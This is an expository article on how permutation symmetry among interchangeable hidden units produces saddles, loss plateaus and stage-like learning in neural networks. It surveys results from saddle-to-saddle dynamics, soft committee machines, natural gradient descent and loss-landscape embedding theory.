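# Permutation symmetry of hidden units and stage-like learning in neural networks

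## Interchangeable units and the argument in outline

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over a set of examples. Training by gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In many networks the loss falls smoothly during training, but in others it barely changes for a long stretch, called a plateau, then drops abruptly and flattens out at a lower level, sometimes several times.

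According to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026), analyses borrowed from statistical mechanics found such plateaus in 1995 in networks whose hidden units had not yet specialized, and geometric work from 2000 onwards traced families of plateaus to redundant hidden units. Both lines of work relate to the fact that the units of a layer are interchangeable. One explanation of stage-like learning starts from this fact and proposes that a wide network passes through states in which it behaves like a narrow one, and that with each drop in the loss it effectively uses one or a few more units.

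### Two shapes of loss curve

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, trained networks with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units to tell apart two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The starting weights were random, with a typical size of one millionth. The loss stayed flat, dropped, stayed flat again and dropped a second time. The plateau between the drops lasted longer for pairs that are hard to distinguish, such as 3 and 5, than for easy ones such as 0 and 1.

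The same kinds of network can also learn without steps if they start from different weights. The best-understood smooth case is the "kernel regime", in which a network behaves almost like a model that is linear in its weights. There the loss falls throughout training without plateaus, quickly at first and then more slowly. So the architecture alone cannot explain the steps.

### A layer as a sum over units

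Most layers in use have the same basic form. Each unit takes the layer's input, computes something from it with its own incoming weights, and multiplies the result by its own outgoing weights. The layer then adds up the contributions. For a network with one hidden layer of H units,

f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φ(x; uᵢ), i = 1, …, H,

where uᵢ stands for the incoming weights of unit i, vᵢ for its outgoing weights, and φ for the computation that all the units share. In a deeper network x becomes whatever the earlier layers pass on, and the later layers process the sum further. Zhang and colleagues show that the form covers three familiar kinds of unit:

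| Unit | Incoming weights u | What φ computes | Outgoing weights v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron | input weights w and a bias b | σ(w·x + b) | the neuron's weights into the next layer |
| Convolutional kernel | the entries of the kernel | σ(u ∗ x), the kernel slid across the input | the weights that read out this kernel's result |
| Attention head | query and key matrices Q and K | softmax(XQKᵀXᵀ)X | the value matrix V |

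Here σ is the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The attention head, the building block of transformers, is the least obvious entry. Its input X is a sequence with one row per position. The queries and keys determine how much each position draws on every other position, the head mixes the rows in those proportions, and V transforms the mixture. To make the head fit the formula, Zhang and colleagues flatten V into one long vector, which they note is not common notation. Because the head fits the formula, any result that follows from the sum alone holds for attention heads as well as neurons.

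θᵢ denotes all the weights of unit i, incoming and outgoing. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so exchanging θ₁ and θ₂ leaves the output unchanged for every input, a property called permutation symmetry. The incoming and outgoing weights must move together, since exchanging only the u's would generally give a different function. A layer of ten distinct units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, all of which compute the same function. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) describes permutation symmetry as the most common symmetry in deep learning, present in virtually all architectures.

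Training respects the symmetry too. Relabelling the units and then training gives the same result as training first and relabelling afterwards. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (2025) starts from this property and notes that it holds for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step, and for Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight.

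### Fixed points, saddles and effective width

Theorists usually replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for a very small learning rate. The weights θ then change continuously according to dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ, where L is the loss. A fixed point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so training that starts there stays there. A saddle point is a fixed point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises or stays flat in others. Near any fixed point the gradient is small and the weights change slowly, so the loss plateaus when a trajectory passes close to a saddle.

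The smallest example has one unit and no activation function: f(x) = v·u·x, trained to reproduce its input. If the inputs have an average square of one, the loss is L = ½(1 − uv)². The gradient vanishes at u = v = 0. Moving from there along u = v lowers the loss and moving along u = −v raises it, so the origin is a saddle. If both weights start at the same small value ε, their product a = uv obeys da/dt = 2a(1 − a). With ε equal to one millionth, a takes about 13.8 units of time to reach one half but only about 2.2 to go from 0.1 to 0.9, so the loss stays on a plateau and then drops suddenly. If both weights start at 0.6 instead, the loss falls fastest at the start and ever more slowly afterwards.

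With one unit, the loss has one plateau and one drop. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a version of this with many steps for networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. Training stays near each saddle for a time of order log(1/ρ), where ρ sets the scale of the starting weights, then moves to the next saddle in a time of order one. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateaus but leave the duration of the drops about the same.

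The argument describes what changes from one saddle to the next in terms of effective width, the smallest number of units with which the same architecture could compute the network's current function. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studies this number for tanh networks under the name "rank". A tanh unit is redundant if its outgoing weight is zero, or if its incoming weight is zero, which makes it a constant that the output bias can absorb. It is also redundant if its incoming weight and bias match those of another unit, either exactly or with both signs reversed. For example, four units that contribute 2 tanh(x + 1), 3 tanh(x + 1), tanh(−x − 1) and 0 · tanh(5x) together compute 4 tanh(x + 1), so the effective width is one.

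For tanh networks this list is complete. In *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) give a new proof of a result that goes back to Sussmann (1992). If no unit is redundant in any of these ways, no narrower network computes the same function, and the weights are unique up to reordering the units and flipping their signs.

Random weights almost never meet such conditions exactly. Strictly speaking, a tanh network with 50 random units has effective width 50, even if its weights are so small that its output is almost zero. The explanation of stage-like learning therefore depends on how close the weights are to a state with smaller effective width. A network with tiny weights is very close to the all-zero state, whose effective width is zero, and for a while it behaves much like a network with no hidden units.

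### Two identical units

Consider a network with one input, one output and two tanh units, the minimal model that Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, use to study plateaus:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x).

Let e be the error, f(x) minus the target, and let angle brackets denote the average over the training data. For the squared loss, gradient flow gives each unit i the equations

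dvᵢ/dt = −⟨e · tanh(wᵢx)⟩

dwᵢ/dt = −vᵢ ⟨e · x / cosh²(wᵢx)⟩.

Both units share the same error because they feed the same output. Apart from the error, each unit's equations contain only its own weights. If w₁ = w₂ and v₁ = v₂ at some moment, both units receive the same update, so their weights remain equal for the rest of training. The network then computes 2v tanh(wx), which a single unit with outgoing weight 2v could also compute, so its effective width is one even though it has two hidden units.

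Two different units can reproduce the target 2 tanh(x) − tanh(4x) exactly, but the identical pair can never fit it, however long training runs. The curve dips below the axis just to the right of zero and then climbs, whereas the identical pair behaves like a single tanh unit, which only rises or only falls. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams pointed out this problem in their report on backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradients. They wrote that if all weights start equal and the solution needs unequal ones, "the system can never learn". Their remedy, starting from small random weights, is still common practice.

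Two units with random starting weights are extremely unlikely to be identical, and Maleknia and Sato add that units which differ at the start cannot become identical in finite time. But they can be nearly identical, and the pair then acts almost like one unit until the difference between them has grown. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes such a plateau ending in narrow networks as small initial asymmetries grow exponentially along the unstable direction of the symmetric fixed point.

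This event is usually called symmetry breaking, which can mislead because the weights move out of a symmetric state while the loss function stays symmetric, with L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(θ₂, θ₁) before, during and after the escape. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the state of the weights by comparing them with their average over all the relabellings in a group. The weights are in a symmetric state if they equal this average and in a symmetry-broken state otherwise. For the exchange of two units, the symmetric states are those in which the units are identical.

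In the theory of stage-like learning, "symmetry breaking" also covers departures from states in which some units are silent (all their weights are zero) or linearly dependent on others. In another literature, which includes *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), the term means altering the architecture before training, for instance by fixing a different pattern of missing connections for each unit, so that fewer settings of the weights represent the same function.

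### Five premises

The full argument, as Zhang and colleagues develop it, has five premises.

1. The units of a layer are interchangeable.
2. The solutions of narrower networks therefore reappear as fixed points of wider ones, and these fixed points are mostly saddles.
3. Gradient flow preserves states of reduced effective width. Units that are equal stay equal, and for suitable φ the same holds for silent units and for proportional or linearly dependent ones.
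4. Near a saddle some weights grow much faster than others, so each escape adds only one or a few effective units.
5. Training starts close to a state of reduced effective width.

Together, they produce a cycle. If all weights start near zero, the network outputs almost nothing, like a network with no units, and sits close to a saddle, which causes the first plateau. The weights grow unevenly, so by the time the output becomes noticeable, they lie close to a state of effective width one. Gradient flow would preserve such a state exactly, and it keeps nearby weights close to it for a while. The weights move towards the best fit that one unit can achieve, and the loss drops. That fit is a fixed point of the one-unit network and hence also of the wide one, where it is typically a saddle, so the loss flattens again. Then the weights that form the next effective unit grow, and the cycle repeats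 until the network has enough effective units to fit the data.

Zhang and colleagues observed this in a network of ten units, each contributing v(u·x)², trained to learn the target x₁² + x₂². Two such units are enough to represent the target. During the middle plateau, one unit had large weights and the weights of the other nine were still near zero. By the end of training, two units had large weights.

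The interchangeability of hidden units creates the saddles and the paths between them, but whether the weights follow those paths depends on how the units grow and on the starting weights. If the units grew evenly, a network could leave the first saddle with all its effective units at once and show no intermediate plateau. If the starting weights were large and random, they would almost surely be far from every state of reduced effective width, and the loss would generally fall without steps.

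Some of the premises are also more secure than others. The first follows from the form of the layer. The existence of the fixed points and the preservation of reduced width are theorems for any network whose layers are sums over units, although calling the fixed points saddles requires some mild extra conditions. Uneven growth depends on the particular φ and the data. Zhang and colleagues derive it for two families of one-hidden-layer network, using an approximation valid while the weights are small, and describe their case for the complete cycle as heuristic. Tanh networks show why this premise matters. They have the fixed points and preserve equal units, as the pair above does, but Zhang and colleagues think they probably lack saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. The person training the network chooses whether the last premise holds.

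Zhang and colleagues presented this work at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They ended the paper by noting that permutation symmetry is also present outside feed-forward networks and supervised learning, and that other researchers have seen stage-like curves in recurrent networks (which process sequences step by step), reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning. They suggested that a broader theory might be possible, with "progressive permutation symmetry breaking as a unifying explanation" for learning in stages, but did not claim to have shown this. Ziyin and colleagues had gone further in February 2025, when they hypothesized that the breaking and restoration of parameter symmetries in general, including permutations, primarily determines how AI systems learn in stages.

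## The first account: units that start alike and then specialize

In 1995 Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, worked out exactly how a network of interchangeable units settles on a plateau and how it leaves. Papers in *Physical Review Letters* and *Physical Review E* gave the details the same year. Their model, which Biehl and Schwarze had introduced shortly before, is the soft committee machine. It has one hidden layer, all its outgoing weights stay at one, and only the incoming weights learn:

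f(x) = Σᵢ σ(uᵢ·x), i = 1, …, K.

The activation σ(z) = erf(z/√2) is an S-shaped function close to tanh. Saad and Solla chose it because it let them calculate the necessary averages by hand.

They used a teacher-student setting, in which one network (the student) learns from examples labelled by another network with known weights (the teacher). The teacher is also a soft committee machine, with M units and weight vectors B₁, …, B_M. Each input x consists of N independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. Training is "on-line", meaning the student takes one gradient step on each example and never reuses it. The student therefore cannot memorize a training set, and the number of examples also measures training time.

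### From weights to overlaps

A student with three units and a million inputs has three million weights, but a handful of numbers is enough to predict its error. These are the overlaps, the dot products between weight vectors:

- Qᵢₖ = uᵢ·uₖ, between two student units (Qᵢᵢ is the squared length of unit i's weight vector);
- Rᵢₙ = uᵢ·Bₙ, between a student unit and a teacher unit.

The network's output depends on x only through the sums zᵢ = uᵢ·x, and the teacher's only through yₙ = Bₙ·x. For random inputs of this kind the z's and y's follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the overlaps are its covariances. The average error on new examples is therefore a function of the overlaps alone. If the teacher vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, it is

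E = M/6 + (1/π) Σᵢₖ arcsin[Qᵢₖ / √((1+Qᵢᵢ)(1+Qₖₖ))] − (2/π) Σᵢₙ arcsin[Rᵢₙ / √(2(1+Qᵢᵢ))].

The overlaps also determine their own future. On each example the update is uᵢ → uᵢ + (η/N) δᵢ x, where η is the learning rate and δᵢ is the teacher's output minus the student's, multiplied by the slope σ′(zᵢ). Taking the dot product with Bₙ shows that Rᵢₙ changes by (η/N) δᵢyₙ. A single step changes it very little, and over many steps the randomness of individual examples averages out. With time t defined as the number of examples divided by N, the result for large N is

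dRᵢₙ/dt = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dt = η⟨δᵢzₖ⟩ + η⟨δₖzᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩.

The η² term comes from the noise of learning from single examples. It becomes negligible at small learning rates, where the equations reduce to gradient flow. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, wrote out every average in closed form, leaving ordinary differential equations that are easy to solve numerically. Three student and three teacher units give 15 equations, whatever the input dimension. The equations are exact as N goes to infinity, and later work has made the derivation rigorous, according to *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*.

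Physicists call such summary quantities order parameters. Relabelling the student's units only reorders the rows of R and the rows and columns of Q.

### The plateau and the split

Saad and Solla solved the equations for three student units and three teacher units, with a learning rate of 0.1. The student's vectors started with random lengths, and their initial overlaps with each other and with the teacher's vectors were at most 10⁻¹². The error fell quickly, stayed constant for a long time, and then decreased to zero.

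The fast phase makes the units alike. A random start leaves every student vector almost perpendicular to every teacher vector, and in that situation the teacher's labels push each student unit in the same direction, along the sum B₁ + B₂ + B₃. The units soon have nearly equal overlaps with each other and with all three teacher units. At small learning rates this state is a fixed point of the equations. For K = M its overlaps are

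Qᵢₖ = 1/(2K−1) for all i and k, including i = k, and Rᵢₙ = 1/√(K(2K−1)).

All student vectors are then identical and point along the diagonal between the teacher vectors, so the effective width is one. For K = 3, the error at this point is 0.0203. A student that always outputs zero has an error of 0.5, so a network that acts as a single unit removes about 96% of that error, and removing the rest requires the units to differ.

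At a finite learning rate the student vectors are not quite identical on the plateau. Each keeps a random component perpendicular to all the teacher vectors, and these components are typically uncorrelated between units. Their squared length grows with the learning rate and adds to the error.

The symmetric state attracts the weights from most directions but is unstable in one. If a student unit overlaps slightly more with one teacher unit than with the others, the difference grows. Each student unit then aligns with a different teacher unit and loses its overlap with the rest. Saad and Solla call this specialization. The pairing depends on the starting weights, and all K! possible pairings are equally good.

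This account differs in two ways from the cycle that Zhang and colleagues describe. The weights can start at ordinary size rather than near zero, because the early dynamics pull the units together. There is also only one plateau, and the drop after it takes the effective width from one to K at once. There is a single drop because the teacher's units are equally important. When Saad and Solla gave the teacher units different strengths, the student left the symmetric state in a sequence of escapes, ordered by the importance of those units.

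The student can have fewer or more hidden units than the teacher. With too few (K < M), training goes through similar stages but ends at a positive error, proportional to M − K when the learning rate is small. With too many, there is still a plateau. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) reports that the plateau's height does not depend on K and that its length is proportional to K, in a model whose equations for the overlaps include a factor of 1/K.

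### How long the plateau lasts

Let S be the difference between a student unit's overlap with the teacher unit it will eventually match and its overlap with any other teacher unit. At the symmetric fixed point S is zero. Near it, the equations are approximately linear, so

dS/dt = λS, and therefore S(t) = S₀ exp(λt),

where S₀ is the small asymmetry left over from the random start. The plateau ends when S becomes comparable to the overlaps themselves, a size that does not depend on S₀. Taking that size as one gives

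t_escape ≈ ln(1/S₀)/λ.

For K = M, Saad and Solla's linear analysis gives 1/λ = (π/2Kη) √(2K−1) (2K+1)^(3/2), which approaches 2πK/η for large K. The plateau therefore lengthens with more units and shortens with a higher learning rate. Above a rate of about √3·π/K (1.8 for three units), however, the student can no longer reach the perfect solution.

The dot product of two random vectors of ordinary length in N dimensions is of order 1/√N. Hence ln(1/S₀) ≈ ½ ln N and

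t_escape ≈ ln N/(2λ).

With three units and a learning rate of 0.1, 1/λ is about 217. The plateau then lasts roughly 750 time units for N = 1,000 inputs and about 1,500 for a million. Since one time unit is N examples, the plateau's length in examples grows as N ln N. Saad and Solla's starting overlaps of at most 10⁻¹² correspond to a plateau of about 6,000 time units, far longer than a random start would produce in a network of realistic size.

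The error stays flat while S grows because separating the units does not change it to first order. Each student unit gains overlap with one teacher unit and loses the same total overlap with the others, and the sum over student units does not change. The units are therefore already separating exponentially during the plateau, long before the error noticeably falls.

The statistics of the input change the rate λ. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) still finds an exponential escape when some input directions vary much more than others, and gives an explicit escape time for that case.

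The logarithm depends on the network being narrow. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, the width k grows in proportion to the input dimension. The student first learns the part of the target that is linear in the input and then the quadratic part, if the activation has one. These two parts determine the weights only up to a rotation that mixes the units. So on the final plateau the student's units differ from one another and its effective width is not small, but none of the units resembles a particular teacher unit.

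The largest overlap ω between a student unit and a teacher unit then grows at a rate proportional to ω^(r−1) instead of ω, where r is the lowest degree above two that appears when the activation is expanded in Hermite polynomials, a series suited to Gaussian inputs. For tanh, r is 3. Because small overlaps grow so slowly, the waiting time depends on a power of 1/ω₀, where ω₀ is the initial overlap, instead of on its logarithm. At a fixed learning rate, the number of examples needed before specialization grows as k^(1+r/2), apart from logarithmic factors, which is k^2.5 for r = 3. Simulations with k up to 560 and r from 3 to 6 agreed with this. The wide network still has a plateau that ends in specialization, but it no longer fits the description of identical units that separate.

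### Similar teacher units and better learning rules

Student units take longer to separate when the parts of the target resemble each other. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* (2002), Inoue, Park and Okada studied two student units and two teacher units and varied the angle κ between the teacher's weight vectors. Under ordinary gradient descent, the length of the plateau grew roughly as κ⁻³, so halving the angle made it about eight times as long.

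Their analysis near the saddle explains much of this. Let ψ be the angle between the two student vectors. When ψ is small, it obeys

dψ/dt = c₁ ψ sin²κ,

where c₁ depends only weakly on κ. For perpendicular teacher vectors this gives the same escape rate as Saad and Solla's formula with K = 2. For small κ the rate falls as κ², which by itself would lengthen the plateau only as κ⁻². The rest may come from the approach to the saddle. The saddle lies between the two teacher vectors, and Inoue and colleagues suggest that a smaller angle forces the student closer to it.

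They then replaced ordinary gradient descent with natural gradient descent, a method due to Amari. Ordinary gradient descent takes the direction that lowers the loss most for a given change in the weights. Natural gradient descent takes the direction that lowers it most for a given change in what the network computes. To measure that change, one treats the network's output as the mean of a Gaussian distribution over possible answers, p(y | x), and calculates the Fisher information matrix

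G = ⟨∇log p · (∇log p)ᵀ⟩,

an average over inputs and outputs. The gradient ∇ is with respect to the weights. The update multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of G.

This matters most exactly where units are alike. If two nearly identical units move apart in opposite directions, their sum hardly changes, so G is almost zero in that direction and its inverse is very large. The method therefore amplifies the weak gradient that separates them. For small ψ and a small learning rate, Inoue and colleagues derived

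dψ/dt = 2η tan²(κ/2)/ψ.

The speed now increases as the units become more alike, so the saddle repels the weights. Solving the equation gives ψ² = ψ₀² + 4η tan²(κ/2) t, which contains no logarithm of the starting asymmetry. Extrapolating to ψ ≈ κ gives a time of order 1/η for any small angle κ. This fits their numerical results, in which the error curves for different angles almost coincided and had practically no plateau. Simulations with 1,000 inputs and fully random starts behaved the same way.

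The low learning rate is essential because, as Rattray and Saad found in *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*, the noise from single examples at larger rates produces a symmetric phase under natural gradient descent too, and the length of this phase grows logarithmically with N. When they gave each method its best possible learning-rate schedule, natural gradient descent was clearly faster than standard gradient descent for a two-unit student with teachers of one, two and three units, and it showed no obvious plateau with the one-unit teacher. Its drawback is that it requires inverting the matrix G, which has (KN)² entries and depends on the distribution of the inputs. This can be done efficiently for Gaussian inputs, but real inputs may be far from Gaussian.

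Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, looked for the best learning rule directly. They kept the general form of the update but replaced δᵢ with the function that lowers the average error most at each example. In simulations with 5,000 inputs, the plateaus were far shorter than with ordinary gradient descent, and in some cases disappeared. The rule lengthened the student vectors and made them point in opposing directions, which enlarged the small random differences between units. With two student units and a one-unit teacher, it switched off one student unit almost immediately.

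Vicente and Caticha acknowledged that their rule requires the distribution of the inputs and the student-teacher overlaps, which someone training a network does not know, and that it is optimal only one step at a time. Early in training, before there is evidence in the examples that the units should differ, the most efficient step is to treat the student as a single unit with a doubled output. A student that always took that step would never leave the plateau. The plateau is therefore hard to avoid partly because acting as one unit is the best short-term choice.

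### More data instead of more time

In on-line learning each step uses a new example, so training for longer always means seeing more data. With a fixed training set, longer training adds no new data, so a network can train indefinitely and still not specialize if there are too few examples to favour specialized weights.

Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998), studied this case without following any training path. They gave every setting of the student's weights a probability proportional to exp(−βP·E_train), where P is the number of training examples, E_train is the average error on them, and β is small when training is noisy, and asked what a typical network drawn from this distribution looks like. Specialized weights fit the data better, but there are far more unspecialized settings. As P grows, the fit counts for more, and at some point the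 typical network becomes specialized.

Their results are exact for very noisy training with correspondingly many examples. The table gives the thresholds for a student and teacher of the same size, as values of the scaled number of examples per weight, a = βP/(NK).

| Units K | Specialized state appears | Specialized state becomes the most probable | Unspecialized state stops being stable |
|---|---|---|---|
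| 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Very many | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πK |

With two hidden units, specialization grows continuously from zero at the threshold, but with three or more it jumps to a nonzero value. Between the second and third thresholds, the better, specialized state is more probable, yet an unspecialized network can stay unspecialized because small changes to its weights do not help. This range is very large for wide networks because its upper end grows with K, the number of hidden units.

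Biehl and colleagues call these transitions the counterparts of the on-line plateaus and trace both to the same symmetry. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik tested the connection in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*. They trained students with 10 units and 150 inputs on a fixed set of 7,500 examples by stochastic gradient descent, and recorded the training and test error at every plateau. At small enough learning rates, these errors lay close to the curves predicted for the specialized and unspecialized states by a theory that does not model time. Above a learning rate of about 2, some plateaus had a clearly higher test error than the theory allows.

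Whether the transition is abrupt depends on the activation and the width. In *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019) compare ReLU with sigmoidal units and find that the transition is continuous for ReLU. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, Afanah and Rosenow (2025) place the ReLU transition at a ≈ 2π, about a tenth of the value for wide networks with the erf activation. They also find that the transition disappears when the teacher's width is a sizeable fraction of the input dimension. Even when that fraction is one tenth, the error falls smoothly as the data increase. Their calculation uses an approximation that is accurate near the transition but less so well beyond it.

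Hidden units can also specialize as the amount of data grows when there are no labels from a teacher. Hou, Wong and Huang (2019), in *Minimal model of permutation symmetry in unsupervised learning*, studied a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one visible and one hidden layer that models the probability of the data. Their machine has two hidden units, and all its weights are +1 or −1. They generated data from a machine with known weights and calculated how well one could infer those weights from a given number of samples.

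With too few samples, the inferred weights carry no information about the true ones. Past a critical number of samples, both inferred units align equally with both true units, learning only the components that the true units share. This breaks the symmetry between a weight vector and its negative, but the two hidden units remain interchangeable. With more data, the inferred units start to differ from each other, and with still more, each matches one of the true units. All these transitions are continuous.

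Similar features make the first of these steps easier. At β = 1, it takes 0.596 samples per input when the true weight vectors have a correlation of 0.3, but only 0.334 when the correlation is 0.8. In the experiments of Inoue and colleagues, similar teacher units slowed training. The findings are compatible because the samples in Hou's model first reveal what the features share, whereas the long plateau in Inoue's experiments comes from the difficulty of telling them apart.

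## Solutions of narrow networks inside wider ones

The plateau in Saad and Solla's model lies near a state in which all the student's units are identical. Similar states exist in every network whose layers are sums over units, whatever the data. Each fixed point of a narrow network reappears in every wider network of the same architecture as a family of fixed points that compute the same function. Fukumizu and Amari proved this in *Local minima and plateaus in hierarchical structures of multilayer perceptrons* (2000) for networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation and a single output.

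### Splitting a unit in two

Suppose that a network of this kind is at a fixed point. Take one of its units, with incoming weights u and outgoing weight a, and replace it with two copies. Both copies keep the incoming weights u, and their outgoing weights are γa and (1 − γ)a, where γ can be any number. The output does not change, because

γa φ(x; u) + (1 − γ)a φ(x; u) = a φ(x; u).

The gradient stays zero as well. For a unit with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v, it has two parts:

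∂L/∂v = ⟨e φ(x; u)⟩ and ∂L/∂u = v⟨e ∇φ(x; u)⟩.

Here ∇ is the derivative with respect to u, and e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output (for the squared loss, the error). The narrow network is at a fixed point, so ⟨e φ(x; u)⟩ = 0 and a⟨e ∇φ(x; u)⟩ = 0. The wide network has the same output and therefore the same e. The gradient for each copy's outgoing weight is ⟨e φ(x; u)⟩, which is zero. The gradients for the two copies' incoming weights are γa⟨e ∇φ(x; u)⟩ and (1 − γ)a⟨e ∇φ(x; u)⟩, which are also zero. The gradients for the other units are the same as in the narrow network.

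Since γ is arbitrary, one fixed point of the narrow network becomes a line of fixed points in the wide one, all with the same loss. Splitting the unit into n copies, with shares λ₁, …, λₙ that add up to one, gives a flat set of dimension n − 1. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, also prove the converse, that if the split network is at a fixed point, the original was too. Because the shares add up to one, at least one is nonzero, and that copy's gradients can vanish only if the original unit's did.

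With several outputs, a and e are vectors with one entry per output. The gradient for the incoming weights of a copy with outgoing weights a′ is then a′ · ⟨e ∇φ⟩, summed over the outputs. At the narrow network's fixed point, only a · ⟨e ∇φ⟩ is guaranteed to be zero, so in general a′ must be a multiple of a for this gradient to vanish. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) impose this condition in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) instead state in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* that any two outgoing vectors that add up to a give a fixed point. All such pairs give the same loss, but the gradient generally vanishes only when both vectors are multiples of a.

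The argument also holds for a layer inside a deep network. Later layers receive the same sum as before, and the copies together pass the same gradient back to earlier layers as the original unit did. Repeating the step widens any number of layers by any number of units. *Embedding Principle* (2021) proves that this works for any data, loss function and activation. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the result to convolutional networks, where width is the number of channels, and Zhang and colleagues extend it to attention heads.

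### Four ways to add a unit

Splitting works for every φ, but if φ has special properties, there are more ways to add a unit without changing the function or leaving the fixed point. Zhang and colleagues list four constructions. In the table, the new unit has weights u′ and v′, and α, β and γ are free numbers.

| New unit | Condition on φ | Weights of the new unit | Change to existing units |
|---|---|---|---|
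| Copy of unit i | none | u′ = uᵢ, v′ = γvᵢ | vᵢ becomes (1 − γ)vᵢ |
| Silent unit | some u₀ makes φ(x; u₀) zero for every x | u′ = u₀, v′ = 0 | none |
| Proportional to unit i | scaling u scales φ by the same factor | u′ = αuᵢ, v′ = βvᵢ | vᵢ becomes (1 − αβ)vᵢ |
| Combination of units | φ is linear in u | u′ = Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ, v′ = Σᵢ βᵢvᵢ | each vᵢ becomes vᵢ − αᵢv′ |

Fukumizu and Amari introduced the first two constructions, and Zhang and colleagues added the others. The additions matter because the saddles that Zhang and colleagues observed during training were of the silent, proportional and combined kinds.

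A silent unit is guaranteed to preserve the narrow network's fixed point only if both its incoming and its outgoing weights have their special values. If the outgoing weight is zero but the incoming weights u′ are arbitrary, the unit contributes nothing, but the gradient for its outgoing weight is ⟨e φ(x; u′)⟩, which need not be zero. A tanh unit with zero incoming weights and an outgoing weight v′ also contributes nothing, but the gradient for its incoming weights is v′⟨e x⟩, which need not be zero either. Fukumizu and colleagues point out that in both cases the wide network computes the narrow network's function but is not, in general, at a fixed point.

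ReLU units allow proportional copies because max(0, αz) = α max(0, z) for positive α. For example, a unit that contributes 6 max(0, x) can become two units that contribute 2 max(0, x) and 2 max(0, 2x).

The last construction applies to linear networks. Their output depends on the weights only through the matrix W = Σᵢ vᵢuᵢᵀ, and the construction leaves W unchanged. The new unit's gradients are combinations of the old units' gradients, which are all zero, so they are zero too.

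### Saddle or local minimum

A fixed point could slow training or stop it permanently, depending on whether some small change to the weights lowers the loss. If no small change does, the point is a local minimum. Ding and colleagues show that neural networks have no local maxima, apart from places where the loss is constant, so every other fixed point is a saddle.

Splitting a unit at a saddle of the narrow network always gives a saddle of the wide one. At a saddle, by definition, some small change to the weights lowers the loss. Moving the incoming weights of all copies together, and dividing the change in the outgoing weight according to their shares of that weight, has the same effect in the wide network. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, add that if the loss curves downwards in some direction at the narrow network's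 saddle, it also does so at every resulting saddle of the wide network.

If the narrow network is at a local minimum, the answer depends on what happens when the copies move apart. Consider a single output and a hidden neuron with φ(x; u) = σ(u·x), and shift the incoming weights of the two copies to

u + (1 − γ)δ and u − γδ,

so that their average, weighted by the shares γ and 1 − γ, is still u. To first order in δ the output does not change. The second-order terms add up to ½γ(1 − γ) a σ″(u·x)(δ·x)², so the loss changes by

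½γ(1 − γ) δᵀHδ, where H = a⟨e σ″(u·x) xxᵀ⟩.

Ding and colleagues call H the inner Hessian. It has one row and one column per input, and the signs of its eigenvalues determine whether pulling the copies apart raises or lowers the loss. The factor γ(1 − γ) is positive if both copies have a share between zero and one, and negative if one of the shares is negative. For a smooth activation, squared loss and a local minimum with nonzero loss, the theorem of Ding and colleagues gives a complete classification whenever H has no zero eigenvalue. For two copies it reads:

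| Eigenvalues of H | γ between 0 and 1 | γ below 0 or above 1 | γ equal to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | local minimum | saddle | saddle |
| All negative | saddle | local minimum | saddle |
| Both signs | saddle | saddle | saddle |

At γ = 0 the curvature formula gives zero, but the loss can still decrease. One copy has an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weights can change without affecting the loss. After they change slightly to some u′, the average ⟨e φ(x; u′)⟩ is usually no longer zero, and a small outgoing weight of the right sign then lowers the loss.

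With more than two copies, the local minima are the points where all the shares are positive if H has only positive eigenvalues, or where exactly one share is positive and the rest are negative if H has only negative eigenvalues. Shares of 1, 1 and −1 match neither pattern, and Ding and colleagues prove that such points are saddles whenever H is nonzero.

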